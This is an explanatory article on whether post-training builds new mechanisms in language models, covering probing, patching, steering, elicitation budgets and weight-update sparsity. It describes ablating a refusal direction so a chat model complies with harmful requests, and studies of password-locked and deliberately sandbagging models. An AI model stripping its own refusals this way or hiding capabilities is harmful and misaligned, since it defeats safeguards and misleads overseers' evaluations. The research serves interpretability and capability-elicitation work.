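# Mechanisms that post-training creates in language models

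## What it means for post-training to create a mechanism

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after it has learned to predict text. It turns a model that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. The change in behavior is obvious to users, but what changes inside the network is less clear. Many researchers have found that post-training mostly strengthens or redirects existing mechanisms. Others have reported components that serve a function in the post-trained model but seem to have no counterpart in the original model.

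Refusal is a convenient example. Suppose someone types "How do I make a bomb?" into a model that has only learned to continue text. The model might continue with an answer, another question from a list, or an alarmed reply from a forum. Once developers have post-trained the model to be an assistant, it will nearly always decline. Both versions have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns input into output, so the reason for the refusal must lie in how the weights changed.

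### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The resulting model, called a base model, produces a refusal only where one is a likely continuation of the text so far.

Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, training the network to imitate the assistant's side of example dialogues. It is usually called instruction tuning when the examples pair instructions with responses. In some of the dialogues, the assistant may refuse harmful requests. A chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens, shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models often handle these markers badly. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base version of Google's Gemma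 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given a request in Gemma's own template.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people or another model have marked the better answer. For example, a refusal that includes an explanation might be marked better than a curt one, and a useful answer better than a needless refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

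One way to create a reasoning model is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes its own attempts at problems whose solutions a program can verify, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. Another way is distillation, in which developers fine-tune the model on the written reasoning of a model that already reasons well.

Tulu 3, an openly documented recipe, applies supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model. The supervised stage uses 939,000 examples, according to *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). The Tulu developers published a checkpoint from each stage, so outsiders can check at which stage a behavior first appeared.

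Readers of the post by Kissane and colleagues pointed out that the pretraining data of Qwen2, an Alibaba model, include instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. They also noted that Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. A base model of this kind has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, so its refusals are weaker evidence of what ordinary web text teaches.

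### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token position in each of several dozen layers. The state at one position can draw only on that position and earlier ones, and the answer comes from the state at the last position. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains this for readers from psychology. To affect the reply, whatever the network computes at a word like "bomb" in the question must therefore reach the position where the reply begins, after the end of the question and the markers of the chat template.

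The state at one position, followed from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. Each component reads from it and adds its own output back:

state after a layer = state before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

Because everything adds, a researcher can take one component's contribution out and leave the rest in place.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each position it can attend to, and copies a mixture of the values at those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. These weights are the head's attention pattern. Feed-forward layers, often called MLP layers, transform the information at each position separately.

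Single neurons in the feed-forward layers tend to respond to many unrelated things, so they are poor units for explaining what a model does. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of internal states that represent something recognizable, such as talk of weapons. To study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a more interpretable replacement for its feed-forward layers, with 30 million features (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

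A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a given behavior. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) gives the usual formal definition, which treats the network as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the output, and an edge links each node to every later node that receives its output. A circuit is a part of this graph that preserves performance on the task when researchers switch off every other edge.

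Features can serve as nodes too, and Lindsey and colleagues drew such a graph for the bomb question. In it, the word "bomb" activates features for weapons. These and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those, together with features for a dialogue between a human and an assistant, activate a cluster for harmful requests and refusals. This cluster makes the word "I", the usual opening of Claude's refusals, more likely. The graph describes the stand-in and not Claude itself, so it is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the real model. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

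Post-training normally adds no attention heads or layers to a model. When a paper reports a "new" attention head, the term refers to an existing head that has taken on a new function.

### Probing, patching, ablation and steering

Four tools recur in almost every study of what post-training changes.

Probing fits a simple classifier to a model's internal states to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe does not show that the model uses that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what the presence of information can prove in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

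Activation patching replaces an internal state from one run with the state from another and measures how the output changes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) recorded a model's states on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and inserted them one at a time while the model judged false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". If inserting a state moved the verdict from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", that state carried the relevant knowledge. The two runs can also come from different models, such as a base model and the assistant trained from it.

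Ablation switches off a component by setting its output to zero or to an average value, to find which behavior gets worse. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal states to induce or suppress a behavior.

The refusal studies use both, following a method from Arditi and colleagues. The refusal direction *r* is the average of a model's internal states *h* over harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones. Adding *r* to *h* steers the model toward refusing. Replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *r̂*)*r̂*, where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one, removes the part of *h* that lies along *r*. If a chat model's refusals depend on that direction, removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests.

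### The claim that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what is there

The claim has a behavioral and a mechanistic version. Zhou and colleagues proposed the behavioral version in 2023 as the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of its answers. In support, Laubrock cites the finding that a suitable prompt or a few good examples can get a base model to produce much of an assistant's behavior. The mechanistic version concerns circuits. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied how models keep track of objects in boxes and concluded, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters" the way a model works.

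One version can be true while the other is false. A base model might contain every fact that an assistant needs, but post-training might still have to build the connection that puts a fact to use. A "superficial" change also need not be near the output. Laubrock studied how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two model families, he combined the lower layers of one training stage with the upper layers of another and found that the weights responsible for the change in judgment were in the early layers.

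If the persistence claim holds for a behavior, a researcher can study the base model once and apply the result to every assistant built on it. The claim seems to hold for truthfulness. Du and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements on the Llama-3.1-8B base model, then applied it to the post-trained version. On statements about cities, it scored 95.9 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for a probe trained on the post-trained model. They suggest that corrections to a base model's stored facts should also carry over.

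The same procedure failed for refusal. The post-trained Llama refused 98 percent of harmful requests. When Du and colleagues removed the refusal direction they found in that model, the rate fell to 1 percent, but removing the direction they found in the base model only lowered it to 95 percent. Such counterexamples matter even if they are rare, because when post-training creates a mechanism, findings about the base model will not carry over, and an audit of the base model cannot detect the mechanism.

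A failed transfer is inconclusive, because the base model may have no refusal mechanism, or it may have one that this recipe did not capture.

### Strengthened, newly triggered, recombined, newly built

The mildest possibility is that post-training *strengthens* a mechanism the base model already has, so that the same circuit does the same job with more effect. For example, a base model may have a circuit that leads from harmful content to a refusal, but usually produce other continuations until post-training amplifies that circuit. Kissane and colleagues interpret their results for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 this way. The three base models they tested already refused 48 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 percent for the chat versions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement for sycophancy,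 the tendency to agree with the user. It compares the early attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion toward the answer. The ten strongest had an average effect of 0.116 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.051 in the base model.

A circuit may also be complete and strong enough but not run on the inputs in question. For example, a base model might write a good refusal when the prompt looks like a help-desk transcript, but produce incoherent text when the same request arrives in a chat template. If fine-tuning teaches the network to treat the template as a help-desk transcript, the old circuit is *newly triggered*. Gupta and colleagues documented a case of this with hints such as "I think the answer is B". Most base models they tested followed wrong hints in plain text. About 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint, were enough to make the Llama-3.1-8B base model follow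 wrong hints in chat format too, largely through attention heads that the pretrained model already had.

A mechanism is *recombined* when post-training connects pieces that already exist in the base model but are not connected there. For example, the base model has features for explosives, poisons and hacking, and it can write an apology, but fine-tuning has to connect the dangerous topics to the apology. Lindsey and colleagues suggest something similar for Claude, that pretraining teaches many separate categories of harm and that fine-tuning connects them. Laubrock's test with negated statements may be another example. Probes could detect whether a statement was true with accuracy at or near the ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected those answers. However, a faint connection that post-training strengthened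 would look much the same from outside.

For a mechanism to be *newly built*, a component or feature must do a job that nothing in the base model did. In the refusal case, the assistant might have a feature for "the user is asking me for something I should decline" when no direction in the base model separated such requests from others. Showing that the same head did something else in the base model would not be enough, since a neighboring head may have done its current job. Lindsey and colleagues report that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features, which suggests that such features are newly built. But pretraining text rarely calls for an assistant's refusal, so a dictionary trained on it could miss these features even if the network had them.

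The line between recombined and newly built mechanisms depends on the level of detail. Every feature is computed from earlier activations, so even a new one combines older material. The useful test is whether the result of the combination, here a general sense of "harmful request", already exists in the base model. One behavior can also fall into more than one category. For example, Du and colleagues took states that carry factual knowledge in base models and patched them into post-trained ones. This nearly always worked, while patching in the reverse direction often failed. They took this to mean that the old representations of facts survive post-training and that new ones develop alongside them.

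Authors rarely separate these cases. They use "new" and "emergent" for anything beyond simple strengthening, which causes some of their disagreement. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park and colleagues call a head emergent if it belongs to the post-trained model's circuit for a task but not to the original model's. This definition covers both heads that took on a new job and heads that already did the same job on other kinds of prompt. They therefore call the heads "novel" in the abstract, but in discussing reinforcement learning they say that it mostly re-optimizes pathways the model already had. If a head was at work in plain text before alignment and became active in chat format afterward, Gupta and colleagues would say it already existed, while Park and colleagues could count it as emergent.

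## How to show that a base model lacks a mechanism

Saying that post-training created a mechanism implies that the base model lacked it. The evidence is usually that a researcher ran the base model on some prompts and did not find the behavior, attention head or feature that appeared after post-training. This evidence is weak, because the mechanism may have been present but missed by the researcher's prompts or tools.

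*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it, which a search for a capability can confuse. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if at least one reasonable prompt gets the model to exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the capability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French-English dictionary is not. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so it is hard to show that a model does not possess a capability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score before fine-tuning does not settle the question either, because a latent ability and an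 absent one can start from the same score.

A base model that never refuses may still contain most of the parts of a refusal circuit, and one that does refuse may use a different mechanism from the chat model. Tests of behavior and tests of internals therefore cannot replace each other. The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Sampling in a format the base model can read

The cheapest test is to sample many responses from the base model and count how often the behavior occurs. Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 responses to harmful requests and finds no refusals. If the true refusal rate is *p* and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* samples is

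(1 − *p*)^*n*

If an event never occurs in *n* observations, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no events is 5 percent. For *n* = 1,000, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 percent. The usual shortcut is the "rule of three", which gives an interval from 0 to 3/*n*. *Missing data as data*, an article on statistics, credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99 percent confidence, the upper bound is about 4.6/*n*, or 0.46 percent for *n* = 1,000.

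A base model that never refuses in 1,000 samples might still refuse once in 500 attempts, because at that rate 1,000 samples would contain no refusal about 14 percent of the time. To bring the upper bound on the refusal rate down to one in 100,000, the researcher would need 300,000 samples without a refusal. Repeating one prompt with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, adds no evidence because every run gives the same text. The same reasoning applies to pass@k, a measure of whether a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts, which researchers use to look for reasoning ability in base models.

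The bound also covers only the prompts and the format that the researcher sampled. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's base model could barely use the chat template, so a thousand samples in that template would bound the refusal rate only there. Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem in their experiments with wrong hints, because four of their six base models barely answered any question correctly in chat format. Researchers can guard against this by checking that the base model can do ordinary tasks in the chosen format. If it cannot answer "What is the capital of France?" in that format, its failure to refuse is not evidence that it lacks a refusal mechanism.

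Even when a base model can read a test's format, it can have the tested ability and still fail because the test also requires something else. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, an open model family, on keeping track of things in a story. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by up to 52.4 percentage points on an explicit test of open-ended questions. It did not improve accuracy on an implicit test of the same ability, and the smallest model fell from 88.5 to 78.0 percent. Anyone who ran only the explicit test could have concluded that instruction tuning built an entity-tracking mechanism.

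If a behavior doesn't appear in samples from a base model, the model doesn't produce it often on that kind of prompt, but it may still have the mechanism.

### Few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the question. For refusal, these might be short dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, followed by a new request. The examples show a base model what kind of document it is continuing, without changing its weights.

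A small amount of added information can greatly improve a pretrained model's performance. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much added information a pretrained model needs to do a task well. The pretrained models they tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark. With only 4,358 added bits (about 545 bytes), the largest model, Olmo3-32B, reached 72.2 percent. At the shortest lengths, the additions that worked best were mostly compressed prompts containing a few examples.

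If few-shot prompts fail, the researcher can rule out that the base model needed only a reminder of the task. If they succeed, the examples themselves may have taught the model the behavior. For instance, ten examples of refusing bomb questions might teach it, within the prompt, to decline anything about bombs. A fairer prompt would use examples from another domain, such as refusals of requests for someone's medical records, and then test on bombs.

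### Probing for the feature

A probe can find a feature that never affects the output, so it can succeed where both kinds of prompting fail. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) searched seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models for a direction that represents explaining by analogy. As in the refusal studies, he took the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, one asking for an analogy (such as "Explain how bar codes work using an analogy") and the other for a technical explanation. He reports that the direction exists in every base model.

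That claim needs some care, because subtracting one average from another always gives some direction. Only one set of prompts contained the word "analogy", so the direction may partly reflect that word. Comparing the base model's direction with the tuned model's gives better evidence. Xu did this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen 2.5 pairs but only 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma 2. Xu attributes the gap to pretraining, since Alibaba mixed instruction data into Qwen's and Google kept it out of Gemma's. If so, a mechanism could seem to exist before post-training in one model and to come from post-training in another only because the developers began instruction training at different points.

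A negative probing result depends on the classifier. A linear probe can miss information that the model encodes in a more complicated way, and any probe can miss information at a layer or token position the researcher did not examine. But a more powerful classifier can find a feature the model never computed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer's internal states preserve, in principle, everything about the input, so a strong enough classifier could work out from those states whether a request is harmful even if the model had not. Researchers learn more when a *simple* probe fails at every layer and relevant position of the base model but succeeds in the tuned model, because this rules out an easily readable version of the feature in the base model. Feature dictionaries need a further check, since a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once, can make a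 shared feature look exclusive to one of them.

### Steering and patching with activations from the tuned model

Most mechanisms have a part that detects a condition and a part that responds to it. In refusal, one part recognizes a harmful request and another produces "I can't help with that." Inserting an activation from the tuned model into the base model supplies the detector's output, so the experiment tests whether the base model already has the part that responds. If the base model then refuses, post-training need not have built the response, though it may have built the detector. Gupta and colleagues got a positive result of this kind with Llama-3.1-8B. One direction, the difference between tuned and base activations at an early layer, made the base model follow wrong hints at least as often as the tuned model did.

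Xu's results show that a model can pass a probing test and fail a steering test. When he added the analogy direction to the Gemma 2 base models, their scores hardly changed. The same method worked on the instruction-tuned Gemmas, raising the 9B model's score from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. This suggests that instruction tuning connected the direction to the output, which would be a case of recombination.

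The score was poorly suited to base models, though, because it combined the quality of the analogy with fluency and with how well the response addressed the question. A model that cannot follow instructions will score badly on the last of these no matter how many analogies it produces. Xu therefore also measured KL divergence, here how much steering changes the model's output probabilities, regardless of the text's quality. It was far lower in the Gemma 2 base models than in their tuned counterparts, which makes it more believable that the base models lack the connection.

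Testing only one steering strength could also have missed the effect in either model family. The tuned Gemmas did best with a steering coefficient of 1 and collapsed at 1.5 and above, while the tuned Qwens were still improving at 2. A negative result over a good range of layers and strengths shows that the base model doesn't respond to that particular vector. The base model might still represent the same property along another direction, as the low similarity for Gemma suggests. Steering with the base model's own direction as well as the tuned model's helps to separate these possibilities.

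### Copying weights between models

Post-training normally leaves the architecture unchanged, so a researcher can copy a component's weights from one model into the same place in the other. Copying the tuned weights into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce the behavior. The reverse swap tests whether the base model's version of the component can still do the job inside the tuned model.

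The second direction is more informative about claims of novelty. If a paper reports a new refusal head, but the tuned model still refuses after someone restores that head's original weights, post-training cannot have built the mechanism in the head's own weights. The head may be doing something new, but only because it now receives different inputs from other layers. If refusals disappear instead, the change in the head's weights mattered, but training could have either given the head a new function or strengthened its old one. Distinguishing these requires a probe or patching experiment on the base model.

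These experiments also need a positive control, in which copying weights does change the behavior. Without one, a null result may only mean that copying weights has no visible effect in this setup. As their positive control, Gupta and colleagues copied early layers from the tuned model into the base model, which then followed wrong hints more often.

### Light fine-tuning on unrelated data

Another way to look for a dormant mechanism is to fine-tune the base model briefly on data that do not demonstrate the behavior. If the behavior appears anyway, the fine-tuning data cannot have taught it directly.

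The best-known experiment of this kind tests instruction following. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a set of 1,030 instructions with good responses and trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on the responses alone. The training text could include a tiramisu recipe, for example, but not the request for it. They then gave each model ordinary instructions and had a language model compare its answers with those of a version trained on the full pairs. If the two versions were equally good, each would win half the time.

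They also trained the base models on single narrow tasks:

| Training data | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Math word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
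| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems answered a question about how US states got their names with a normal paragraph. The chess-trained models were the exception and answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games begin in one of a few ways.

Training on responses alone could still teach a model to pair instructions with responses if many responses repeat the instruction ("Here is a recipe for tiramisu"). The team estimated that just under 10 percent did. With the rephrasing roughly removed, OLMo's win rate was 43.3 percent, almost the same as before. The team also checked whether the base models already matched responses to instructions. The Llama base model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4 percent of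 the time, compared with 77.4 percent after instruction tuning. The base model could therefore already match responses to instructions, but both responses were too improbable for it to write either one.

Finally, Hewitt and colleagues kept the base model's weights unchanged and multiplied its probability for each next word by a factor from three handwritten rules. The rules made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, penalized repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. For example, they lowered the probabilities of "I" and "We" because the base model often began mistaken refusals with those words. This version of Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of comparisons. Removing any one rule lowered the rate to between 10.4 and 16.3 percent.

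This is strong evidence that base models possess a basic form of instruction following. The OLMo result matters most because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining, which nobody outside Meta can check for Llama. The experiments are weaker evidence about what full instruction tuning does. A win rate of 24 percent is far below 50 percent, and many of the rule-based model's answers were coherent but not good. Instruction tuning could also build a second, better mechanism alongside the old one. Testing this would require checking whether the tuned model uses the same components as the base model.

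### Models with an ability that researchers hid on purpose

When light fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, it is hard to know how strongly this suggests that the ability is absent, because nobody knows whether an ordinary base model has it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models that were known to have the ability. They trained each *password-locked* model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote good code with the password and imitated Pythia-1B's poor code without it. The team then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password.

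On tasks with long answers, such as coding and math, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one area of a locked test usually unlocked the other areas too, even when each area had its own password.

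The failures are more useful for judging claims of absence, since each one is a search that missed something that was certainly there:

- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, left performance well short of the hidden level on several tasks, however many the team used.
- Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. It did poorly on competition math when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at such problems.
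- Fine-tuning on a domain that the team had never locked was not very effective.

The last of these is directly relevant to light fine-tuning with unrelated data, which can show that a mechanism exists, as it did for Hewitt and colleagues, but can also miss one. An ability may be easier to bring out in a base model than in the models Greenblatt and colleagues used, since nobody has trained the base model to hide anything. But they had trained their models to do the task well before training them to hide the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back.

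They also tested whether it mattered that the lock was added late, using small models that learned to compose simple number functions. Some models had the lock from the start of training, and others got it through fine-tuning. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still not many. Abilities that pretraining leaves dormant may also need somewhat more data to unlock than the main experiments suggest.

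Later work shows that neither prompting nor fine-tuning always recovers more of a hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports tests of both on versions of Mistral. In the password-locked version of the base model, a five-shot prompt gave 57.8 percent accuracy, while fine-tuning gave 39.2 percent with a small set of added weights and 28.2 percent with all weights trainable. In a version where researchers had hidden the ability by circuit-breaking instead, the prompt gave 26.8 percent and fine-tuning gave 55.2 or 58.4 percent. Fine-tuning therefore can't replace prompting, and a claim that a base model lacks a mechanism should rest on both.

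### How much fine-tuning is allowed

If 200 examples fail to bring out a behavior, a researcher can try 2,000 and then 200,000, but at some point the model will show the behavior because the examples taught it. The claim that a base model lacks a mechanism therefore has no definite meaning until the researcher states an elicitation budget, which is the amount of prompting and training that counts as bringing out what was already there.

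The number of examples is a crude measure of this budget, since one worked proof contains more than one multiple-choice letter. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring what training adds in bits. Imagine sending someone the answers in a training set, one at a time, when both sides have identical copies of the model. Each answer costs few bits if the model expected it and many if it did not, and after each one both sides update their copies. The *excess description length* is the total cost minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

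EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{*i*−1}; *x_i*, *y_i*) − *n* · *L*_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on answer *y_i* to question *x_i* before it trains on that answer, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new questions. If the answers are random, training cannot lower the loss on new ones, and EDL is about zero. If the model already has the ability and only needs to learn which task the user wants, the loss falls quickly and EDL stays small.

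Answer format can distort the figure, because a model that has to learn to write "The answer is 4" instead of "4" will absorb information early in training that has nothing to do with arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer. Their paper gives theory and simplified examples. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models and reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level. In many cases, a few bits from one example recovered a large part of a model's best performance.

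Another approach is to count how many parameters must be trained to produce an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny share of the model's billions. A third approach is to train without human labels, so that the labels cannot have supplied any ability that results. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this could match or exceed training with human labels across several tasks, including training a general assistant.

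Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task for a given model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to that model's weights. The program might contain a compressed prompt, a compressed training set or a small set of new weights, so all three can be compared by length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper bounds. For the pretrained Olmo3-7B, the best score they could reach on grade-school math required a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little. Part of the drop in length may be due to the post-training data, which included the benchmark's training material.

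They don't set a length below which adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. Instead, they report the whole curve of length against score. Researchers who claim that a base model lacks a mechanism could do the same. For example, "no refusals after fine-tuning on 200, 1,000 or 5,000 examples of unrelated dialogue" is much more informative than "no refusals".

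They also ran their methods on networks with random weights, which shows how much a model can learn within the budget without pretraining. On grade-school math, the best score with Olmo3-7B's architecture was 1.1 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the pretrained model. On IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, it was 26.6 percent, compared with 68.5 percent. So the random-weight network reached nearly two fifths of the pretrained model's IFEval score without pretrained knowledge.

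This control is too easy to pass for a claim about one mechanism, because a random network will fail at nearly everything that involves language, whether or not the pretrained model had the mechanism in question. The amount of information is also weaker evidence for simple mechanisms than for complex abilities. A kilobyte cannot contain the skill of solving math problems, so that skill must already have been in the model, but a kilobyte is enough for a rule such as "decline when the request mentions explosives", at least in a model that already understands the words. If light fine-tuning produces refusals, it may have built a small new connection instead of activating an existing one. A better control would use the same budget to teach the base model an arbitrary rule of similar size that it cannot have learned before, such as declining questions about a made-up chemical. If the arbitrary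 rule takes just as little training, fast learning is no evidence that the refusal mechanism already existed.

### A checklist for claims of novelty

1. What exactly was missing from the base model: the behavior, a feature, or a connection between features?
2. Could the base model do ordinary tasks in the format of the test?
3. How many independent samples did the researchers take, and what is the highest rate consistent with finding nothing?
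4. Did they try few-shot prompts, with examples that did not give the answer away?
5. Did they test the base model's internals with both its own directions and the tuned model's, over a range of layers, positions and strengths?
6. Did the same test find a mechanism in a case where one was known to exist?
7. How much fine-tuning did they try, on what data, and how quickly does the same amount teach an arbitrary new rule?
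8. Did the pretraining data already include instructions or assistant dialogue?

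## What the size of the weight change can and cannot show

A small weight change does not show that nearly all the mechanisms in the final model come from pretraining, because a tiny change in the right place can redirect an attention head. A more theoretical argument for persistence concludes that they do, since pretraining set nearly everything about the weights. It relies on the premises that post-training moves the weights a short distance, that reinforcement learning leaves many of them unchanged, and that very simple updates can often produce the same gains. These premises are roughly true, although rounding inflates some of the published figures.

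### How far the weights move

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow-FT* that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B's base and instruct versions differ by less than 2 percent on average. Relying on this similarity, they fine-tuned the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the instruct model, which worked better than fine-tuning the instruct model directly.

Another common measure is the norm of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of the original weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found ratios of 1 to 13 percent for seven pairs of base and instruct models from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8 percent, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than 0.5 percent.

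Altaf also tested how well the size of an update predicts its effect. He added random numbers to the weights of the Qwen3-0.6B base model, matching the size of the real post-training update in every matrix. Accuracy on grade-school math fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. The instruct model, which has the real update, scored 64.5 percent.

In another experiment, he trained one model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers and a second on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half, so that it had no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model chose the preferred answer 65 percent of the time and the second 51 percent. Yet the two weight updates had the same size and much the same shape, and their main directions overlapped almost as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs. The experiment used one small model, and the preference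 learning was fairly weak, but it shows that an update's size, shape and main directions can be largely unrelated to what the model learned.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models from before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use broadly to include DPO. Depending on the model, 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights stayed the same. The figure was 86 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model with about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged.

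The changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix in the network. When the team repeated two training runs and updated only those weights, the resulting models were almost identical to the original ones and scored at least as well on the tests.

Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with 8 significant binary digits, so a change that is small relative to the weight disappears. Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, however small the weights were. At their strictest threshold, the unchanged share for one Mistral model fell from 81 to 52 percent. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted only identical stored values as unchanged and found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged in a newer set of models. When they raised the learning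 rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the effect of rounding while training Qwen3-30B-A3B. The training software kept a high-precision copy of the weights and rounded it to bfloat16 to generate text. In an average step, more than 99 percent of the high-precision weights changed, but only 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the rounded ones did. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports similar sparsity for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and explains that the changes hidden by rounding accumulate until they cross a rounding boundary. Figures for a single step are therefore a poor guide to how many weights a whole training run changes.

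Still, a weight with the same stored value in both models cannot explain a difference between them, regardless of why it stayed the same. The difference can come from a very small share of the weights. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the usual optimizer, which sets a separate step size for each weight. The models did about as well on math as those trained with AdamW and better on coding, although only 0.02 to 0.46 percent of their weights had changed. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.02 percent is still 1.6 million weights.

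### Low-rank updates

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A rank-one update reads one direction from a layer's input and writes one direction to its output. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank addition. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that even rank-one additions can match full training in reinforcement learning.

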